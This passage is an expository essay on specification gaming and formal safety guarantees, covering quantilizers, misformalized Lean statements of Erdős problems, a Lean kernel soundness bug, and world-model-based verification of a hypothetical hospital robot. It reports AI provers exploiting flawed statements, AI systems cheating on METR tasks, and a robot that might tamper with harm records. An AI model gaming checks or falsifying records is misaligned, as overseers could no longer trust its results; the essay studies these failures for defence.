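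That is only half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues get millions or billions of terabytes because they suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes. Their theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other is. A second theorem allows groups of equally good outcomes, and they argue that the requirement stays enormous if all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are. That condition seems too strong. "Every patient is asleep and breathing normally" covers countless sequences of oximeter readings, and the robot can nearly always bring about one of them, even though any particular sequence may rarely be attainable. For such a group p is close to 1, so the theorem requires only a few bits.

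### Optimizing less

If the danger comes from selecting the highest-scoring plan, the robot could instead choose at random among high-scoring plans. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces Jessica Taylor's design for such agents, which she calls quantilizers. The table applies the idea to the million plans, with wrong plans again two standard deviations ahead.

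| How the robot chooses | Average score, in standard deviations | Chance of a wrong plan |
|---|---|---|
| any plan that passes | 0 | 0.1% |
| at random from the best 10% | 1.8 | 0.8% |
| at random from the best 1% | 2.7 | 3.7% |
| at random from the best 0.1% | 3.4 | 13% |
| the single best plan | 5.3 | 82% |

The robot can therefore gain a fair amount with little risk. Even if all 1,000 wrong plans were among the best 100,000, a random choice from that group would be wrong only 1% of the time. This 1% limit does not depend on the bell curves or the size of the gap. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a related result for an agent that explores every state and then stays in a random one with a high observed reward. The agent's average loss is close to zero if few states have corrupted rewards.

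However, quantilizers need a trustworthy source of plans. If another optimizer proposed the million plans, far more than 0.1% of them might be wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises this problem and adds that designers may be tempted to narrow the selection, because doing so seems to improve performance until the system suddenly fails. Small risks also accumulate, so a robot that chooses from the best 10% on 600 independent occasions will almost certainly carry out at least one wrong plan.

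Another remedy is to give the robot a goal that it can fully satisfy, such as six hours of sleep for each patient. A forum post on *aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs* advocates agents that do not maximize any objective function. If the target is modest, such as one standard deviation above the average plan, a random choice among the plans that meet it is wrong only about 0.5% of the time. But if the robot tries to make success as certain as possible, it is maximizing again, because a larger dose makes six hours of sleep more certain.

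Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other changes. The robot could keep everything its objective omits at its present level, but it would have to know what those things are. Or people could update the objective at regular intervals, which provably helps if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy with very little information about the designers' wishes improves on doing nothing useful, provided the agent optimizes it weakly enough. Their theorem does not identify that proxy or the right amount of optimization. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, for methods that pick among a language model's answers, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimization gets stronger. Designers who can measure the true reward could therefore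 stop when it begins to fall.

### Looking for counterexamples first

The engineers can also run the search themselves before they deploy the robot. Of the ten highest-scoring plans among the million, about six are wrong, whereas a random sample of 1,000 plans contains only one wrong plan on average. Inspecting the highest-scoring plans is therefore a far more efficient way to find wrong ones, as long as the engineers can recognize them.

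Model finders help with mistakes in the specification. *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (2025) describes a tool that takes several candidate specifications in Alloy and produces as few concrete cases as possible to distinguish them. For the rule about patient b, the case of two doses of 4 mg in one night would be enough. The staff can say whether they would allow those doses without having to read a formula, and the robot then doesn't have to choose between readings.

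Alloy's Analyzer searches exhaustively, but only among structures up to a fixed size. According to *Using Alloy to model-check visual design notations* (2008), its users rely on the small scope hypothesis, that a high proportion of specification errors appear in small examples. The hypothesis is plausible for a rule that accidentally permits nothing. But the Analyzer can't show that extra oxygen hides slow breathing unless the engineers included oxygen and breathing in the description.

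Finding most of the wrong plans may not be enough either. If the engineers exclude 900 of the 1,000, a randomly chosen plan is ten times less likely to be wrong, but the chance that the best plan is wrong falls only from 82% to about 22%.

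## Evidence from automated proof and checked software

A gap between what a check accepts and what people wanted is easier to study in mathematics than on a hospital ward, because mathematics needs no sensor or classifier to determine when a symbol applies. Mathematicians can write statements and proofs in Lean, a programming language whose central program, the kernel, checks every step. If the kernel works properly, an accepted proof can mislead people only because its statement differs from what they meant.

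AI systems now produce many such proofs. The best-documented cases concern problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand of these problems and records which are still open.

### Problems that turned out too easy

In late 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Erdős problem 124 to Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic. Within hours it found a proof and wrote it in Lean. The problem starts with several whole numbers, called bases, each at least 3. The sum of 1/(d − 1) over all the bases d must be at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 just meet this condition, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of the bases that uses each power of each base at most once.

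Erdős stated the problem in three papers, but in two of them he left out the key hypothesis that 1 does not count as a power. If it does count, the answer is yes by Brown's criterion, a known result. Suppose we list all the powers in order of size. By the criterion, every whole number is a sum of terms from the list if the first term is 1 and no later term exceeds the sum of all earlier terms by more than 1. For any power x, the smaller powers of a base d add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). These sums total at least x − 1 over all the bases, so the list meets the criterion. Without the 1s, the list for 3, 4 and 7 begins with 3 and the criterion doesn't apply.

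Alexeev took the Lean statement from a public collection described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026). That statement had its own fault, an unintended extra hypothesis, which weakens a claim by letting the proof assume more. The fault was harmless because Aristotle's proof didn't use the hypothesis. The omission that made the problem easy was in Erdős's own papers, so comparing the Lean statement with those two papers would not have revealed it.

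Erdős problem 728 had a similar defect. The problem is whether a!b! can divide n!(a + b − n)! when a + b exceeds n by more than a given multiple of log n, and neither a nor b is too small compared with n. As written, it has a trivial solution in which a and b both equal n, because the two products are then identical and a + b exceeds n by n. The question is interesting only if the excess must also stay below some larger multiple of log n. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), it was unclear which version Erdős intended. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced a Lean proof, the first recognized case of an AI system autonomously solving an Erdős problem for which nobody could find an earlier solution.

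The mathematician John Baez reports a third case, problem 480, in which Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formalization. Sometimes people correct the statement before anyone claims a result. *h1* (2026) reports Lean proofs of eight statements from the *Formal Conjectures* collection, including two that its prover found after the statement was corrected.

### How often formal statements go wrong

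The collection contains 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures. Its contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations. This count includes cases in which the Lean version matched its source but the source was wrong.

| What went wrong | Cases fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lean parsed the formula differently from its writer | 9 | a misplaced bracket put "= ∞" inside a limit |
| Lean's types or operations behaved unexpectedly | 103 | a definition required odd coefficients even beyond a polynomial's degree |
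| The formula misrepresented the text | 140 | a hypothesis in the text was missing from the formula |
| The text left a convention unstated | 23 | the text meant only sufficiently large numbers |
| The text changed as people repeated it | 15 | "= ℵ₀" replaced "≤ ℵ₀" |
| The source contained a mathematical error | 1 | problem 728 lacked an upper limit |

The definition of odd coefficients requires every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd, including those beyond its degree. Those coefficients are 0, which is even, so no polynomial meets the definition. Any claim about all polynomials with odd coefficients is then true simply because there are none.

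The example of an unstated convention comes from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems. The question is whether, for any two sets of whole numbers from 1 to N with at least N^0.49 members each, some member of one set plus some member of the other must be composite, meaning a product of smaller numbers. If N is 1, both sets can be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime. A mathematician would ignore this case, but it makes a literal version of the conjecture false.

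Some errors about Lean's operations involve subtraction. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 is 0. If the ward's engineers used natural numbers to require that a patient's limit minus the dose be at least 0, every dose would pass, even one above the limit.

The 291 cases are not an error rate, because they include only the errors that somebody found. An audit of 100 statements provides a better estimate. It covered a random sample of the statements not marked as open, and found 14 that did not faithfully express what they should:

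- 7 differed slightly in meaning, but were still valid problems and at least as hard as the intended ones.
- 4 were impossible to prove as written.
- 3 were weaker than the intended claim.

Only the last three could make a proof seem to establish more than it did, and at most two of them allowed a trivial shortcut. The four unprovable statements err on the safe side, as do the axioms that keep a harmless robot off the ward. *Formal Conjectures* treats 14% as a lower bound, since the audit may have missed some errors. That is high for a collection in which experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution.

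The errors are more common among the statements that AI systems prove, because some mistakes make a statement easier to prove. The collection's maintainers regularly run AI provers on it and inspect the results by hand. This mostly reveals misformalizations, so they treat it as a way to test the statements. They also add simple test statements about each new definition, for example to check whether it holds in an easy case. About a third of the collection is such supporting material.

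There is also evidence that careful formalization can work well. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses 492 conjectures about integer sequences that an AI system translated into Lean. Another system, AlphaProof Nexus, resolved 44 of them, and human reviewers found no misformalizations among those 44. *OEIS Open* nevertheless says that some of the 492 are probably misformalized, and that these are probably easier to resolve than the others.

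AlphaProof Nexus had a more mixed record on Erdős problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that it solved 9 of the 353 it attempted. But Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that these nine Lean statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. The answer to one of the others, problem 741, depended on the meaning of "density", roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. For some sets, this share keeps fluctuating as one counts further, so mathematicians also define an upper and a lower density. AlphaProof Nexus disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density stayed open. This is the moderate kind of indeterminacy that Lewis described, and a mathematician can remove it by specifying which density is meant.

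### Correct answers to the wrong question

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a research system called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems then marked as open. Unlike Aristotle, it wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical English. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, had human experts examine the 212 answers that Aletheia's own verifier considered potentially correct. The experts reached a definite verdict on 200 of them:

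| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| correct, but only on a reading Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| correct on the intended reading | 13 |

Most of the 50 resulted from ambiguous notation or definitions. The website states its conventions, but Aletheia had not received them, so it often chose another legitimate meaning of a technical term. In other cases the website or Erdős had left something out. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial question that the website had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts then determined that it was the wrong question.

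Of Aletheia's 63 correct answers, 50 solved an unintended reading of the problem. Those 50 are only about 7% of the 700 problems, so they don't show that four fifths of the problems were badly stated. They make up most of the correct answers because the intended problems were mostly too hard for Aletheia, while many of the misread versions were trivial.

Translating the problems into Lean would have forced someone to choose one meaning for each ambiguous term, but not necessarily the right one. Feng and colleagues write that an expert still has to decide whether a formally verified proof addresses the intended question. Checking what the problems meant, and whether someone had already solved them, took their team longer than checking the proofs.

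### How FrontierMath Erdős checks its statements

FrontierMath Erdős, which the research organization Epoch AI released in September 2026, asks AI systems to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of the statements from the *Formal Conjectures* collection. Where the collection had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that best represented it. An AI pipeline translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom reviewed each translation for faithfulness. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that any two points at distance 1 have different colours. Because the benchmark needs claims to prove or disprove, it turns this question into three conjectures, one for each of the answers 5, 6 and 7.

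Another program, Comparator, guards against cheating. It accepts a proof only if the final statement, and every definition the statement depends on, is identical to a trusted copy, and if the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. An AI system therefore can't pass by proving an easier statement that looks similar, or by redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial. But Comparator doesn't check whether the trusted copy expresses what Erdős meant. That depends on Bloom and the collection's reviewers.

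A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures at a cost of at most $300 each, and four other systems resolved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra resolved five in total. Adamczewski and Bloom treat all five as genuine answers to Erdős's questions. One was problem 1, from 1931, which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of n whole numbers between 1 and N in which different selections always have different sums. Erdős asked whether N must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra proved that it need not be.

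Astra made 172 complete attempts on 56 of the 63 unresolved conjectures, between two and five on each, and resolved none of them. If one of these conjectures had contained a trivial loophole, Astra would probably have found it. The conjectures could still contain errors that leave a problem as hard as before or make it impossible to prove.

Writing the statement before anyone has a proof also helps, because nobody can adjust it to suit the proof. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, that he had found with Claude Fable. A formal proof then confirmed the counterexample against a statement already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection.

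### Weak specifications for software

A specification for a computer program can be too weak in the same way as a mathematical statement, even when the program is proved to meet it. Suppose the ward's engineers ask an AI system for a program that sorts the day's doses by time, together with a proof that the output is always in order. A program that returns an empty list for every input meets this specification, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The engineers also need to require that the output contain exactly the doses in the input.

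The 20% rate of vacuous passes for hardware specifications at IBM is not directly comparable to the 3% rate of weakened statements in the audit, because the IBM figure is from first runs, while reviewers had already checked the audited statements.

Tests without proofs have the same weakness, and it can greatly change how capable an AI system appears. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by the time skilled people need. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it did not. METR does not regard these figures as robust, so their ratio is only a rough indication. The words "task" and "complete" mean the same in both estimates, which differ only in what counts as a success.

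### A false proof that Lean accepted

According to the Collatz conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance, and the kernel accepted it.

The proof was invalid. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes an account by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. The proof exploited a bug in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways to build its members, and in a nested one a member can contain, for example, a list of other members. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", a statement that is false by definition. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

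The Collatz conjecture was stated and understood correctly, but the conclusion didn't follow from the axioms. In the soundness argument about the ward, this would be a failure of the first step, which says that S is provable from T. An unintended model cannot explain such a failure. Reinterpreting "Harms" can make a false safety claim true, but no structure makes "False" true, because its meaning is fixed, like that of "not". A kernel that accepts a proof of "False" will accept a proof of any statement, whatever its symbols mean.

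The remedies therefore differ too. A second, independently written kernel can catch a mistake in the first, and slides from Lean (2026) list several such kernels. This doesn't always work, since according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, an independent kernel called Nanoda also accepted the Collatz proof. If a statement is too weak, adding kernels doesn't help, because every correct kernel would accept a valid proof of it.

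*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* reports that anyone who reviewed Kumar's proof, including the AI system Claude, could find the trick. It also describes a wager about whether a false proof will survive both human and AI scrutiny within a year. AI systems may help people produce false proofs as well as detect them. Days before the Collatz proof, the release notes of Lean (2026) announced a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug did not affect the recommended way of using Comparator to check proofs from people or systems that might cheat.

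### Why nonstandard models are absent

Nobody needed a model from the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems to explain what went wrong in any of these cases. This is partly to be expected on logical grounds, since extra models can only prevent proofs, which makes accepted proofs the wrong place to look for them.

Evidence that nonstandard models block proofs would have to come from failed proof attempts, which are harder to interpret. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the ZFC axioms may not settle the Hadwiger–Nelson problem. The number of colours would then differ between models of ZFC, and no AI system could prove any of the three conjectures true. But failed attempts alone don't show whether a conjecture is unprovable or just very hard. The clearest examples of nonstandard models that block proofs are still the infinite lists and trees in program verification, such as those that Elad and colleagues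 found.

Erdős problem 918 is about uncountable sets, but the error people found in it was an ordinary one. The problem uses the infinite sizes ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂, where ℵ₀ is the size of the natural numbers and the others are the next two larger sizes. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with links between some of them. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours that lets every two linked points differ in colour. The problem asks whether a graph with ℵ₂ points and chromatic number ℵ₂ can exist if every part of it with ℵ₁ points has chromatic number ℵ₀. Skolem's paradox is about such sizes, and a countable model of set theory would give "ℵ₁" and "ℵ₂" unintended meanings, but the error here was to require a chromatic number of exactly ℵ₀ instead of at most ℵ₀. No graph can meet the exact condition, because if we take ℵ₁ of the points and drop all the links between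 them, one colour is enough. The original paper by Erdős and András Hajnal said "at most", and a later paper by Erdős left it out.

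## World-model-based safety specifications and their main obstacle

To trust a Lean proof about whole numbers, people need to check the statement and trust the kernel. A proof that a robot will not harm anyone also depends on a description of the robot's surroundings, and on something that decides which events in that description count as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that has three components:

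- a world model of the system's surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states in the terms of that model which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

In the formal definition, a world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The set can contain several distributions because the designers may not know the exact probabilities. The specification gives each pair of a policy and a world model a score between 0 and 1, which the verifier calculates or estimates. On the ward, the score could be the probability that nobody comes to harm during one night, and the staff could require at least 0.999. The calculation doesn't use the real ward, so a policy can get a perfect score with an inaccurate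 world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | Specification | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | the robot gives any dose it likes |
| 1 | human judges rate the system by intuition | nurses watch the robot for a week and approve it |
| 2 | natural language that a black-box AI system interprets | "don't harm patients", as a language model understands it |
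| 3 | hand-written formal rules for limited properties | no dose above 5 mg |
| 4 | logic at the top level, with uninterpreted neural components for some human concepts | S, with a trained classifier for "Harms" |
| 5 | parts that an AI system writes and people audit | S, with an AI-written definition of "Harms" that doctors check line by line |
| 6 | hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | S, with the doctors' own full definition of harm |
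| 7 | everything people might want in every context | the ward's rules are one small part |

At level 4, "Harms" is a bare symbol in the logic and gets its meaning from a network's training. This is attractive for concepts that people can recognize but not define. However, the staff can then have a valid proof without knowing exactly what it is about.

Many useful specifications need no such concept. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot produce certain pathogens, and AI hardware that works only in a permitted location. A rule for a whole system can also be simpler than rules for its parts. For example, one can formally define safe driving for a self-driving car without defining what it means to recognize every object correctly.

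World models are ranked too, and the top rank has no world model because the specification must hold in every possible world. "Never send command 1" can meet that standard because it concerns only the robot's output, but a rule about harm cannot, because whether a dose harms someone depends on the patient.

### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al.) shows how a verifier could work when nobody knows which world model is right. It treats harm as a yes-or-no event H and doesn't define it. The method needs a process that produces data about harm, which the paper leaves to future work.

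The verifier starts with a list of theories, each with a prior probability. Every theory predicts what the robot will observe and how likely H is after each action. As observations come in, theories that predicted them well become more probable. The verifier keeps a set of plausible theories and adopts the most pessimistic prediction of harm among them. Averaging the predictions would be risky because the correct theory may be in the minority. To choose the set, the verifier ranks the theories by their current probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

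Suppose the robot is considering a 2 mg dose for patient b, and there are three theories:

| Theory | Current probability | Predicted chance of harm | Kept if α = 0.05 | Kept if α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b reacts normally | 90% | 0.1% | yes | yes |
| b is sensitive to the sedative | 8% | 20% | yes | yes |
| b is allergic to it | 2% | 90% | no | yes |

The average prediction is 3.5%, but the pessimistic rule gives 20% for the larger α and 90% for the smaller one. Let p be the prior probability of the true theory. Bengio and his co-authors prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/p, the pessimistic figure is never below the true chance of harm, however long the robot operates. If p is 20%, this minimum probability is 75% for the larger α and 95% for the smaller one. A more reliable guarantee therefore makes the robot more cautious, and if p is zero, there is no guarantee.

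They also tested the rule in a simulation where an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions, and a reward above a certain threshold set off an explosion. With a very small α, the rule rejected almost every action, and with α close to 1, the agent often set off the explosion. At values in between, the rule performed about as well as simple averaging, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The theorem is sound, but so far it has offered little practical advantage.

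Since H has no definition, the bound applies to whatever H means in each theory. Bengio and his co-authors compare a theory in which H means that harm has occurred with one in which H means that someone has recorded harm. As long as the records are correct, the two theories make the same predictions, so data can't change their relative probability. If α is small enough, the verifier probably keeps both. If tampering with the records is also harmful under the theory about actual harm, the robot can avoid it even the first time.

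This defends well against a robot that would falsify the nurses' notes, but it doesn't help with slow damage that the nurses have overlooked from the start. Their notes have been wrong all along, so they count as evidence against any theory that correctly predicts the damage and also predicts that the notes will record it.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. In early 2024, the programme's goals were to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

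The programme's director has since revised both aims. In *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 of the programme's thesis (May 2026), Ammann explains that AI has advanced faster than ARIA expected. ARIA therefore moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to tools for formal modelling and proof. It also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and now concentrates on making society more resilient.

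The first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified software, including an operating system's core, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, one of them a manned helicopter. Security also suits formal methods because many of its specifications concern memory, permissions and messages, and do not need to define harm.

Ammann expects AI systems to take over much of the work of finding proofs. As they do, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore funds ways for people to audit these, for example by searching for counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Someone who receives a proof also needs evidence that it is about the system they actually have.

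One kind of specification in the thesis limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. A robot that never gives medicine would meet this specification trivially, so the engineers would also have to require it to treat patients.

### Is the world too complicated to model?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. He doubts that anyone will have models and measurements detailed enough to prove how an AI system's actions affect something as complicated as a human body.

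Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. But they reply that a guarantee can allow for errors in the world model, as in the earlier calculation for 600 decisions. For human behaviour, they suggest listing everything a person might do and proving that the system is safe in each case. The engineers would not have to predict whether a nurse will turn up the oxygen, because the proof would cover both possibilities. However, if the list is long, there may be very few doses that the robot can prove safe.

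They also argue that an AI system is a serious threat only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably. Such a system must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is a reasonable argument that such models could exist, but it doesn't show that people could check them. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate.

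They reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should do, so the difficulty of writing specifications is not unique to theirs. That is fair, but a bad specification does more damage to an approach meant to provide a guarantee.

### An argument from entropy

Some critics go further and argue that nobody could write a complete specification of harm. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove this with information theory. Let O be the correct verdict on a randomly chosen case, harmful or harmless. Its entropy H(O) measures how uncertain the verdict is before we consult the specification. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification I removes. Young's theorem is that some uncertainty always remains:

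I(O; I) < H(O)

It is easiest to take I as the specification's verdict on each case, since a fixed text does not vary from case to case. Information theory then guarantees only that I(O; I) ≤ H(O), with equality if the specification's verdict always determines the correct one. Young argues for the strict inequality, I(O; I) < H(O), on the grounds that harm is external to the specification and must therefore contain information that the specification lacks. This doesn't follow, because a record can fully determine a fact external to it. Whether a vial holds more than 5 mg is external to the pharmacy's records, for example, but accurate records determine the answer. Young's premise that something is always missing assumes what the theorem was supposed to prove. In a later passage about testing the theory, Young states the inequality with ≤.

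Young also proposes the ratio of I(O; I) to H(O) as a measure of safety, where a higher ratio means a better aligned system. The table shows this ratio for the ward's four action–patient pairs, which are equally likely. Only (1, a) is a case of harm.

| Pairs that the specification calls harmful | Information in bits | Ratio | Cases of harm it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, a) | 0.81 | 1 | none |
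| (1, a) and (1, b) | 0.31 | 0.38 | none |
| all except (1, a) | 0.81 | 1 | (1, a) |
| none | 0 | 0 | (1, a) |

The third specification is wrong about every pair but gets a perfect ratio, because reversing its verdicts gives the right answers. The second is incomplete because it forbids a harmless action, but a robot that obeys it harms nobody. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss such "conservative" specifications, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that incompleteness alone does not make a specification unsafe, because its safety also depends on the task, the environment and the available actions.

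Young's argument about disagreement is stronger. If half the staff would call an hour's drowsiness harm and we ask one of them at random, no specification can predict the answer. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* quotes a philosopher who calls the concept "a Frankensteinian jumble", yet the proposal for the EU's AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times. This disagreement limits how well any specification can match everyone's opinion, but the staff can still prove S for the broadest reading of "harm".

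*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) makes the more modest claim that some tasks are extremely hard to specify. It reports a conjecture that many would need over a million lines of code, and adds that people may not agree on what the code should require. The million-line figure is only a guess, unlike the lower bound by Marklund and colleagues, which follows from explicit assumptions. Even if the guess is right, writing and auditing a specification that long would be a lot of work but not impossible.

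### Specifications that stop changing

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed specification of human values is enough by itself to keep an AI system aligned as it becomes more capable and meets new situations. The argument combines three problems:

- Data about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose.
- Values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure, so no single ranking of outcomes represents them all.
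- An AI system changes the world in which it operates, and the concepts in its specification may stop fitting that world.

Spizzirri argues that the known remedies undermine one another. For instance, one can keep several goals separate instead of ranking all outcomes on one scale, but the goals may change meaning as the system operates.

In the April 2026 version of the paper, Spizzirri writes that the trap closes when a specification stops changing in response to the process it governs, and does not claim that specification is impossible. Spizzirri adds that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision, and the ward's robot is such a tool.

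A safety specification also avoids much of the difficulty with data and rankings. The staff can decide that the robot must not harm patients, so they don't have to derive S from anyone's behaviour. S also only divides actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, without ranking outcomes. People with different values can often agree on that division, although they may still argue about borderline cases.

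The problem of a changing world is more serious. In one of Spizzirri's examples, an assistant must get users' consent before taking important actions. At first, consent means what everyone expects, but users later come to trust the assistant so much that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant still follows the written rule, but the rule no longer protects what it was meant to.

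The same could happen on the ward if the robot's reports were so good that nurses relied on them and visited patients less. The nurses would then record less harm, even if patients were no better off, and a classifier trained on the new records would learn a narrower concept of harm.

As a partial answer, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. They would also monitor it for signs that the world model is wrong. But such a monitor compares predictions with observations, so it detects no error if the model correctly predicts that nurses will record little harm.

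### Solving one problem at a time

To see which obstacle matters most, we can imagine removing only one. Suppose the ward has a level 4 specification.

| Problem | Accident it could cause | The guarantee with only this problem solved |
|---|---|---|
| logical indeterminacy | none | the same as before |
| misformalization | the rule only requires a permitted action to spare somebody, so the robot performs action 1 and harms a | the formula expresses the intended rule, but the model and the classifier may be wrong |
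| inaccurate world model | the model omits b's allergy | the predicted effects are correct, but the classifier may call a harmful one harmless |
| faulty binding | extra oxygen hides slow breathing from the classifier | the classifier recognizes harm in every predicted state, but some predictions may be wrong |
| a change in the system's concepts | after an update, the classifier reads a variable that has changed its meaning | the guarantee survives updates, along with all its other faults |

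Logical indeterminacy here means the kind that Putnam's permutations produce. Discovering what makes "Harms" refer to harm would not change how the robot's program runs. Deciding whether drowsiness counts as harm would change how it runs, but the staff can decide that without a theory of reference.

Each of the other problems can harm a patient, so the comparison depends on how easily the engineers can find the fault. Anyone who looks for counterexamples to the badly written rule will soon find action 1. A mistake in the world model leads to a failed prediction, which can be detected if someone measures the effect, and the engineers can allow for a known rate of such mistakes. But a faulty binding may produce no visible error. In the oxygen case, the readings match the model's predictions, the proof is valid and the classifier labels the outcome harmless. Only someone who can recognize harm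 without the classifier will notice the fault, and a planner that searches for high scores is likely to find these cases first.

For a broad concept such as harm, the binding is probably the main obstacle. If engineers had a classifier that recognized harm in any state, including states nobody had seen before, they would know how to look for the remaining kinds of fault. In mathematics, most of the remaining faults are misformalizations. Verified security software lies in between, since it also needs an accurate model of the hardware.

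### When a world model replaces its concepts

Peter de Blanc described the problem of changing concepts in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent predicts and evaluates the results of its actions using an ontology, the states and objects in its model. If it adopts a better ontology, a goal expressed in the old terms may no longer be well defined.

Suppose the robot's first world model has one number for each patient's oxygen, and its replacement has a separate number for each organ. The rule that oxygen must stay above 90% could now apply to the average, to the brain or to whichever organ has the least. The rule doesn't specify which, because the old model had only one number per patient.

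De Blanc suggests a method for simple models with finitely many states. It looks for a translation between the old and new states that preserves, as nearly as possible, the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Because the method uses only the structure of the two models, it has the same weakness as axioms. If patients a and b respond identically to every dose in both models, a translation that swaps them fits just as well. The swap doesn't affect S, which protects all patients alike, but it would apply a special limit on patient b's dose to patient a instead. A permutation of the kind Putnam described could therefore injure someone. The engineers can prevent this by using the cables to identify which variables in the new model belong to which patient.

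The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues avoids part of this problem because its specification uses the concepts of the world model, which can be separate from those of the AI system. The robot's internal concepts can change completely as long as the verifier still checks each action against the same model. The problem remains when the world model itself is updated, and for specifications that mention the robot's internal states, such as the requirement that it assert only what it accepts.

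### Whether reference is a distraction

The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that a proof of a program's correctness shows that the program meets its specification, and that both rest on a model of the world. The proof doesn't show whether the model fits the world.

Smith's example is a false alarm from October 1960, when an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon, a possibility the designers had not considered. The officers assessing the report found an attack implausible, partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York.

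The designers at Thule knew what "missile" meant but forgot the moon, and they could have made the same mistake with a complete answer to Putnam. This is the strongest argument for treating indeterminacy as a distraction. Engineers who worry about permuted readings are spending time on the only problem in the table that causes no accidents, when they could be looking for what their model leaves out.

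However, Smith's example uses a word that people already understood. At level 4, "Harms" gets its meaning from a network, and the engineers must ask which of the network's learned variables, if any, stands for harm. The same question arises about "person" for the household robot that must let no harm come to people. A variable that stands for "visible human shape" may match "person" on every training image but miss a child under a blanket.

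This resembles Putnam's problem because several candidates meet all the constraints so far. There may even be nothing that settles which of them the variable "really" represents, because causal theories have trouble choosing among the links of a causal chain. But the candidates give different results for the child under the blanket, and the engineers can put a blanket over a doll and see what the robot does. They don't need a theory of what the variable represents if they can establish how it behaves in the cases that matter.

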